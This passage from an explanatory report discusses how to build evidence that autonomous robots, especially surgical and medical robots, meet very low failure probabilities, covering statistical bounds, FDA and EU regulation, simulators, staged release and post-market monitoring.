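For nuclear robots, participants wanted safety claims to cover only the autonomous parts, with proven technology used for the rest. Across the sectors, they asked for simulation as well as physical tests, and for proof that an operator can step in. They also wanted evidence that the AI and the safety system are independent of each other. Abeywickrama and colleagues do not report a numerical failure rate that any of the bodies would accept.

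### Sites that people can't easily reach

Inspection robots often work where a failure would hurt nobody directly, so a team can let the robot fail in a mock-up and count the failures. Suppose a robot gets stuck in one of every 50 missions, and a worker then has to enter a radioactive room to retrieve it. If every inspection used to require an entry, the robot still avoids 98% of those entries. The team could estimate a 2% failure rate from a few hundred trials, without methods for rare events.

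Some failures can cause harm even when no one is near the robot. A stuck robot may block a drain or a valve, and a missed defect may cause an accident months later. If the robot misses 5% of thin spots in a pipe wall, two inspections would both miss 0.25% of them if the misses are independent. But a probe that can't sit flat on a pipe bend will miss the same spot at every inspection. The team can measure the miss rate on test pipes with thin spots in known places, including bends. Finding 59 out of 59 thin spots would support a miss rate below 5% at 95% confidence.

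Limited access also makes it harder to choose a safe backup action. The underwater robots in the workshop example return to the surface if a fault occurs, but a robot inside a flooded tunnel can't. The safety case has to show that the robot can reach a state from which someone can recover it, even without contact with the operator. Proof is harder to obtain underwater than on land. *Underwater Embodied Intelligence for Autonomous Robots* (2026) reports that rigorous stability proofs for systems with learned parts remain limited when currents change, sensors give an incomplete picture and thrusters reach their limits.

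Remote sites also produce little operating data. At 20 missions a year, completing 3,000 missions without a failure would take 150 years. The operator could pool records from several sites, but would then have to argue that their conditions are similar. Radiation, for instance, can degrade a sensor over months, and records from a clean laboratory would not include that effect.

### European rules for learned safety functions

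From 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation requires an independent body, not just the manufacturer, to assess the conformity of machinery in which machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" ensures a safety function. It is unclear whether this wording covers a network trained once and then frozen. If a conventional cut-off enforces the probe's force limit, the safety function isn't learned, so the rule probably doesn't apply.

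The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, technical documentation and human oversight. An amendment known as the Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties. According to the National Law Review, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as safety components in the supply of water, gas or electricity, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Until then at least, the Machinery Regulation will be the main EU safety law for a robot like the probe. Neither law sets a maximum failure probability.

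### The objection from confirmation bias

People arguing that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, raised this objection to safety cases in 2011 and recommended that engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. One recent example was the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that the safety case was full of errors, and that many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because the type had flown for 30 years.

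A well-organised argument may make the bias harder to notice. *ACCESS* (2024), which develops an assurance case for an underwater vehicle, describes a structured case as a useful way to explain safety evidence to non-specialists, but those readers are also the least likely to spot a weak step in the argument.

Bloomfield and Rushby respond in their work on Assurance 2.0 by making the search for defeaters part of the case. The team records each doubt along with its answer, and reviewers can build a case for the opposite conclusion. Engineers who rely on a checklist or their own judgement can be just as biased as those who write a safety case, and they leave less of their reasoning for others to examine. That is a good reason to write the argument down, although the team can record only the doubts that somebody thought of.

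A regulator could measure how thoroughly reviewers check a safety case by planting errors in a copy of it, much as a team can test a failure search by planting faults in a controller. Suppose the reviewers find 6 of 10 planted errors and 12 real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the case contained about 20 real errors, and the reviewers missed about 8.

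## Evidence for robots in healthcare

Surgeons control nearly all the surgical robots in hospitals today. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* describes these machines as a way for surgeons to move instruments through small incisions with the help of a computer. The long record of robotic surgery is therefore mostly about surgeons' performance and contains very little about learned controllers.

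### How much surgical robots do alone

Yang (2017), in *Medical robotics*, proposed six levels of autonomy, from 0 for a robot that only follows its user's commands to 5 for one that works without a human. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, used a similar scale that starts at 1. They screened 37,981 database records and found 49 surgical robots that the FDA had cleared between 2015 and 2023, some of them older models with new features.

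| Level | What the robot does | Robots | With clinical test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 | 13 |
| 2 | Carries out preprogrammed actions for one task | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | Proposes a plan for the patient and carries it out after the surgeon approves it | 3 | 3 |
| 4 and 5 | Works with little or no supervision | 0 | none |

The often-quoted figure that 86% of cleared surgical robots are at level 1 comes from the first row. The three robots at level 3 mill bone for knee and hip implants, guide needles for prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles.

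Other researchers would fill in the table differently. Yang puts remote-controlled robots at level 0. *Surgery 4.0* (2026) counts bone milling as level 4, because the robot removes the bone by itself once the surgeon has approved the plan. A level therefore means little unless you know which scale was used, and none of the scales gives a failure probability. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the risk depends on the procedure.

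A robot can also be autonomous without machine learning. A milling robot, for example, follows a path planned from a scan, and the bone it cuts hardly deforms. Manufacturers told the FDA about machine learning in only 2 of the 49 robots and advertised it for 3 more. Lee and colleagues say it was used to align the robot with the patient's anatomy, steer the camera and measure distances. As far as the FDA documents show, no cleared robot used a learned controller to move an instrument through tissue.

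### Eight gallbladders

Learned controllers have gone further in the laboratory. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRT-H*, trained one to perform part of a gallbladder removal on organs taken from pigs. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, an article about the experiment, the team recorded about 17 hours of people operating a da Vinci surgical robot on 34 organs. Every 3 seconds, one neural network uses recent camera images to choose an instruction, either the next step of the operation or a correction such as "move right arm to the right". A second network turns the instruction into about 2 seconds of motion.

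The robot completed all 17 steps on each of eight new organs. Eight successes in eight attempts are consistent with a failure rate of up to 31% at 95% confidence. Counting the 136 individual steps instead doesn't tighten this bound for whole operations. If the steps were independent and equally hard, the upper bound would be 2.2% per step, but a robot that fails on 2.2% of its steps has a 31% chance of failing at least once in 17 steps.

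The robot got a perfect score despite making mistakes, because it corrected them. The first network predicted the next step correctly 97% of the time. If it did equally well during the operations, it chose a wrong step about once every 100 seconds. Recovering from errors is a strength, but errors that are harmless on a dead organ might harm a patient. A surgeon who cuts the wrong duct can't undo it by trying again, so a safety claim would have to count some corrected mistakes as failures.

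Kim and colleagues say the robot worked without human intervention, although people loaded clips and changed tools when it paused. In a preliminary comparison, the robot was about 41% slower than an expert surgeon. The organs didn't bleed or move with breathing, so 3,000 more successes on similar organs wouldn't test whether the robot can handle either condition.

Saeidi (2021), in *Breaking Barriers in Robotic Soft Tissue Surgery*, describes an earlier robot that joined sections of bowel in living pigs at level 3. It relied on hand-written planning rules and markers on the tissue, so its results are weak evidence of how a learned controller would perform on a moving, bleeding patient. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* (2026), a review, reports no clinical investigations of autonomous surgical AI on human patients.

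### Millions of operations and an unknown number of failures

MedDeviceGuide's *Robotic Surgery Devices* reports more than 3.1 million da Vinci operations in 2025, 18% more than in 2024. A clinical study of 30 patients without a failure supports an upper bound of 9.5% on the failure rate. A year of da Vinci operations without a failure would support a bound of one in a million. But surgeons controlled the robots' movements in those operations, and nobody examined every patient for a given kind of failure.

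The FDA instead has a public database of adverse-event reports. Manufacturers and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, and manufacturers must also report malfunctions that could cause such harm if they happened again. Doctors and patients can report voluntarily. A research team that included Nancy Leveson, the critic of safety cases, counted 10,624 reports about robotic surgery from 2000 to 2013. These included 144 deaths and 1,391 injuries, and most of the other reports described malfunctions.

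Dividing the reports by the number of operations gives a failure rate only if every failure leads to a report. If only a share r of failures does, then n operations without a report support an upper bound of about

3.0/(rn).

With 3.1 million operations and r at 10%, that is one in 100,000 instead of one in a million. Nobody knows r, and it probably varies with the kind of failure. Staff notice an instrument that breaks, but tissue damage from slightly too much force can look like an ordinary complication. The share of failures reported can also change over time. Publicity about a lawsuit may prompt reports of old cases and make a robot seem to have become more dangerous.

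The number of uses is often missing too. Suppose the public database holds 20 reports about an automated function on a robot model used in 3.1 million operations. If surgeons used the function in every operation, the rate is about 6 reports per million uses. If they used it in 1% of operations, the rate is about 650 per million. The database doesn't show how often they used it.

Reports are still a good way to discover unforeseen kinds of failure, like the rib missing from the probe's simulator. A patient registry works better for estimating failure rates, because hospitals enrol patients before anyone knows how they will fare. The FDA has urged academic and research institutions, professional societies, experts and manufacturers to set up such registries for robotic surgery, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA warns over use of robotically assisted surgical devices*.

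### How a simulator replaced animal tests

Outside surgery, some medical devices already act without waiting for a person. FDA slides on autonomous devices mention implants that correct abnormal heart rhythms and insulin pumps that adjust the dose themselves. The pumps are the best precedent for the probe because the FDA accepted a simulator as part of the evidence for them.

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it. Too much insulin can make them lose consciousness. An automated system acts as a closed-loop controller, reading a glucose sensor every few minutes and setting the dose that an insulin pump delivers. Developers used to test such controllers on animals before trying them on people, but in 2008 the FDA accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova as a substitute for those tests.

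The UVA/Padova simulator uses equations to model how carbohydrate passes from the gut into the blood, how the liver releases glucose, how tissues take it up, and how insulin spreads from under the skin. It also models sensor and pump errors. The researchers based the equations on measurements from 204 people without diabetes, then adjusted them to represent the disease. They created 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children), each with different parameters. A developer can give all 300 the same meal and see whose glucose falls too low, which would be impossible with a few laboratory animals.

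Trials on people were still necessary. Kovatchev and colleagues reported the first multinational trial in 2010. They designed their controller entirely in the simulator and then tested it on 20 adults. Episodes of low glucose at night fell from 23 with the patients' usual treatment to 5 with the controller.

A six-month trial published in 2019 tested a later system that grew out of the Virginia work. None of the 112 patients who used it had a severe episode of low glucose, which supports an upper bound of 2.6% on each patient's risk over six months. One patient did develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin, because the tubing that carries insulin into the body failed, and equations for human physiology can't predict how often that happens.

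The early simulator was also less realistic at low glucose levels, where the danger lies. Its developers later improved this and added glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. So the 2008 version could screen out bad controllers before the first human trial but was poorly suited to estimating the rate of rare emergencies, and the FDA didn't accept it for that purpose.

A probe team could reasonably ask for a similar arrangement, with simulation replacing some animal tests before human trials. However, the probe is harder to simulate because contact force depends on exactly where the probe touches the patient and can change in hundredths of a second, while glucose changes over minutes.

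### What the FDA asks of a model

In November 2023 the FDA published guidance on when it will find a computational model credible. The manufacturer works through these steps:

1. State the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, meaning what the model will predict and what other evidence bears on the same question.
3. Assess the model risk, which combines the model's influence on the decision with the harm that a wrong decision could do.
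4. Set credibility goals that match this risk, gather the evidence and judge whether it is good enough.

The evidence for a computational model can include checks that the program solves its equations correctly and comparisons with bench tests, animals or patients. The FDA distinguishes between testing a model against the data used to set its parameters and testing it against new data. This distinction matters for the spring law for soft tissue, which fitted the recorded presses well but overestimated the safe depth by more than a millimetre.

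The insulin simulator had limited influence because human trials came next. A simulator that supplied the probe's one-in-a-million figure would have about as much influence as a model can have, because no affordable trial could show that the figure was wrong. The simulator would therefore need the strongest validation, but nearly all the available data would come from ordinary presses at around 5 newtons.

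The FDA also expects manufacturers to explain why their validation tests are relevant to the context of use. For a rare harm, most of the argument depends on that explanation. The team could press phantoms at 8 to 10 newtons to check the force law near the limit. It would still need separate evidence of how often patients' tissue and movements produce forces in that range.

The guidance sets no general accuracy target or number of validation tests. It covers models based on physics or physiology, not models learned purely from data, so a video world model would fall outside it. It is less clear whether the guidance covers a physical model with a learned correction.

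### The 2026 draft guidance and workshop

The FDA published draft guidance on robotically assisted surgical devices on 24 September (FDA, *CDRH New*, 2026). *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026) describes a 50-page document on what manufacturers should submit, covering subjects such as delay, control of instrument motion, software, clinical data and training.

According to the insurer Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), the draft applies to robots under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner. It doesn't cover autonomous robots or robots that a surgeon operates from outside the operating room, although the FDA says that some recommendations may be relevant to them. A learned controller that operates while a surgeon watches could arguably count as either supervised or autonomous.

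RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reports that industry and patient groups have asked the FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements and to address questions about animal testing and the evaluation of simulations.

Animal tests and simulations find different problems. Ten operations on living pigs without a failure support an upper bound of only 26% on the failure rate, so animal tests are a poor way to measure a low rate. But they can reveal effects of bleeding or breathing that engineers did not think to model, which a simulator would miss even over millions of operations. The case for replacing animal tests with simulations is therefore good for testing an instrument's reach or speed, but weaker for the first tests of a learned controller on living tissue.

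The FDA scheduled a public workshop on autonomous and remotely operated robotic medical devices for 2 and 3 December 2026. In its announcement, *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026), the agency invites manufacturers, healthcare providers and patients to share their experience and help it weigh benefits and risks. Medmarc lists terminology among the workshop's topics, so the agency was still deciding what to call these devices.

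In August 2026 ARPA-H, a US health agency, announced up to $175.3 million in research funding over five years for autonomous surgical robots, including some that would treat strokes from inside the blood vessels.

### Releasing a robot in stages

A manufacturer can begin with shadow deployment, in which the software receives real data and computes what it would do while a person does the work. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists this among the kinds of clinical evidence that the FDA is considering for devices with generative AI. The data come from real patients in their real proportions, which helps to check the operating distribution. But shadow deployment doesn't show the results of the controller's own actions. If the controller would have tilted the probe slightly wrong, the next data it receives still depend on the person's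 movement, so the record doesn't show what the error would have led to.

Under supervised use, the robot acts and a surgeon can stop it. This works well for slow mistakes, such as moving towards the wrong duct, but badly for an overload. A person needs about a quarter of a second to react, and a probe moving at 10 millimetres per second travels 2.5 millimetres in that time. On tissue with a stiffness of 1.6 newtons per millimetre, this raises the force by 4 newtons, from a normal 5 to 9, which is over the limit of 8.8.

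Supervision also makes the record harder to interpret. When a surgeon stops the robot, nobody knows whether it would have caused harm. Self-driving cars have the same problem with human takeovers. The team could replay each stopped press in a simulator, but the results would again depend on how well the simulator matches reality.

The size of each stage limits how many patients a bad controller can injure. After n presses without an overload, the upper bound on the overload probability is about 3.0/n. If the true probability is right at this bound, the next m presses will cause 3.0m/n overloads on average. Suppose the team starts with 300 clean presses and wants to reach 3.0 million:

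| Size of each stage, compared with all earlier presses | Average overloads in the next stage, at the bound | Stages needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.0 | 14 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 23 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 97 |

Small stages are safer only if the team reviews each one before starting the next, and 97 reviews would take a long time. Smaller stages also don't reduce the total number of clean presses needed.

### Narrow indications

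A manufacturer can also ask for approval of one use at a time, which the FDA calls an indication, to shrink the operating distribution. In the probe example, one patient in 100 had a higher average force, which raised the overload probability from 1.0 to 1.9 in a million. If the clinic could recognise and exclude those patients, the probability would return to 1.0 in a million. But the excluded patients would get no benefit from the robot, and adding them later would require new evidence.

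Using a surgical robot for a new medical purpose can change what counts as a failure, as well as which patients are treated. In 2021 the FDA reminded patients that nobody had established the safety of robotic surgery for breast removal or for preventing or treating breast cancer. Part of the concern was that cancer might return years later, which can happen even after a flawless operation. In *FDA Issues Unsupported Safety Warning Regarding Surgical Robots for Cancer Treatment*, Shapiro and Mullen (2021) objected that the agency was treating robots almost like therapies responsible for long-term results.

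The dispute continues. In December 2025 the FDA cleared a da Vinci model for nipple-sparing mastectomy. A petition listed on Congress.wiki, *Request that the FDA Immediately Rescind or Amend 510(k) Clearance K252675* (2026), asks the agency to withdraw that use until long-term cancer data exist. Shapiro and Mullen have a point that a robot is a tool and the surgeon chooses the operation. But if the robot changes how much tissue a surgeon can see or remove, it could also affect cancer outcomes, and only years of follow-up can show whether it does.

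### Plans for changing the controller

A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer get the FDA's agreement to updates in advance. The plan describes the permitted changes, the tests each new version must pass and the effects the manufacturer expects. SAGES, a society of surgeons, describes the FDA's guidance on these plans as part of the agency's response to devices that no longer have fixed functions (2025).

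The statistical benefit comes from fixing the test beforehand, because a team that picks its test after seeing the results can usually find one that the new version passes. But the plan doesn't transfer the old version's record to the new one. A hundred probes make about 417,000 presses a month. If the team replaces the controller every month and counts only the current version's presses, even a month without failures can't support a bound below about 7 in a million. To claim one in a million, the team would have to keep the controller unchanged for at least seven months or justify carrying over part of the old record.

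### Monitoring after approval

Once the robot is in wide use, its failures become frequent enough to count. At the claimed rate of one overload per million presses, a hundred probes would cause five overloads a year. Suppose the manufacturer investigates whenever it counts ten or more in a year. A robot that meets the claim would trigger an investigation in about 3% of years, and one with twice the claimed rate would trigger one in 54%. Monitoring can therefore miss a doubling of the risk for a year or more. A robot ten times worse than claimed would reach ten overloads in about ten weeks.

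Missing reports make this monitoring much weaker. If staff report only half the overloads, the manufacturer has to wait for six reports in a year before investigating to keep false alarms below 5%, and a robot with twice the claimed rate would then trigger an investigation in only 38% of years. A simple remedy for the probe is to have the robot record the peak force of every press. The log then provides the number of failures, near misses and uses. The robot needs a second force sensor, because a frozen sensor would record an overload as an ordinary press.

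### How much doubt to accept before approval

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices with generative AI. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about benefits and risks before approval if monitoring afterwards is stronger. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* stresses that the paper is not policy. The discussion paper isn't specifically about robots, but the same question applies to any device whose failures are too rare to show up in a trial.

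The argument for accepting more doubt is that patients also suffer while they wait. Suppose 10,000 patients a year have a manual treatment that injures one in 1,000, or ten people a year. The manufacturer is 90% sure that its robot would injure only one a year, but there is a 10% chance that it would injure 20. On average the robot would injure

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9

people a year, so a three-year delay would cost about 21 injuries. The robot remains the better choice on average until the doubt reaches 47%. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) makes a similar point about access, warning that poorly calibrated rules could delay useful tools. The Chamber represents device manufacturers, among others, but it does say that rules can be badly calibrated in either direction.

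This calculation depends on the manual treatment being dangerous. If a sonographer with an ordinary ultrasound probe almost never hurts anyone, a robot can prevent few injuries, and even a small chance that it is much worse will outweigh that benefit. The case for a robot is stronger for strokes, where a patient far from a specialist may otherwise not be treated in time. The calculation also depends on the 10%, and a manufacturer has an incentive to choose a low number.

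The discussion paper offers one way to address that doubt, which is to test a device's competence much as examiners test a doctor's. Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* quotes the FDA's reasoning that nobody tests clinicians on every situation they may meet. But an exam is informative about a doctor partly because we have long experience of how doctors who pass it go on to perform. We have no such record for learned surgical controllers, and a controller that passes every test case might still fail in a way that no doctor would. According to the article, the FDA would also almost certainly need new legislation to adopt this approach.

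Of the 49 surgical robots that Lee and colleagues reviewed, 44 reached the US market through a route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Lee and colleagues warn of "predicate creep", in which small differences between successive devices add up to a very different device. If the FDA accepts a learned controller on thin evidence, later manufacturers could cite it as the device to match, and the doubt about the first controller would apply to theirs too. Lee and colleagues mention speculation that robots at levels 4 and 5 may have to go through the FDA's strictest process instead, which would take longer and favour large companies.

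Some doubt about a failure probability of one in a million is unavoidable before approval, because only wide use can produce a long enough record. Accepting that doubt is easier to defend for the probe than for many devices. An overload is immediate, the robot can log it, and the clinic can stop using the robot the same day. When the harm is a cancer that returns after ten years, thousands of patients may have had the operation before the first results arrive, even if the manufacturer staged the release carefully.
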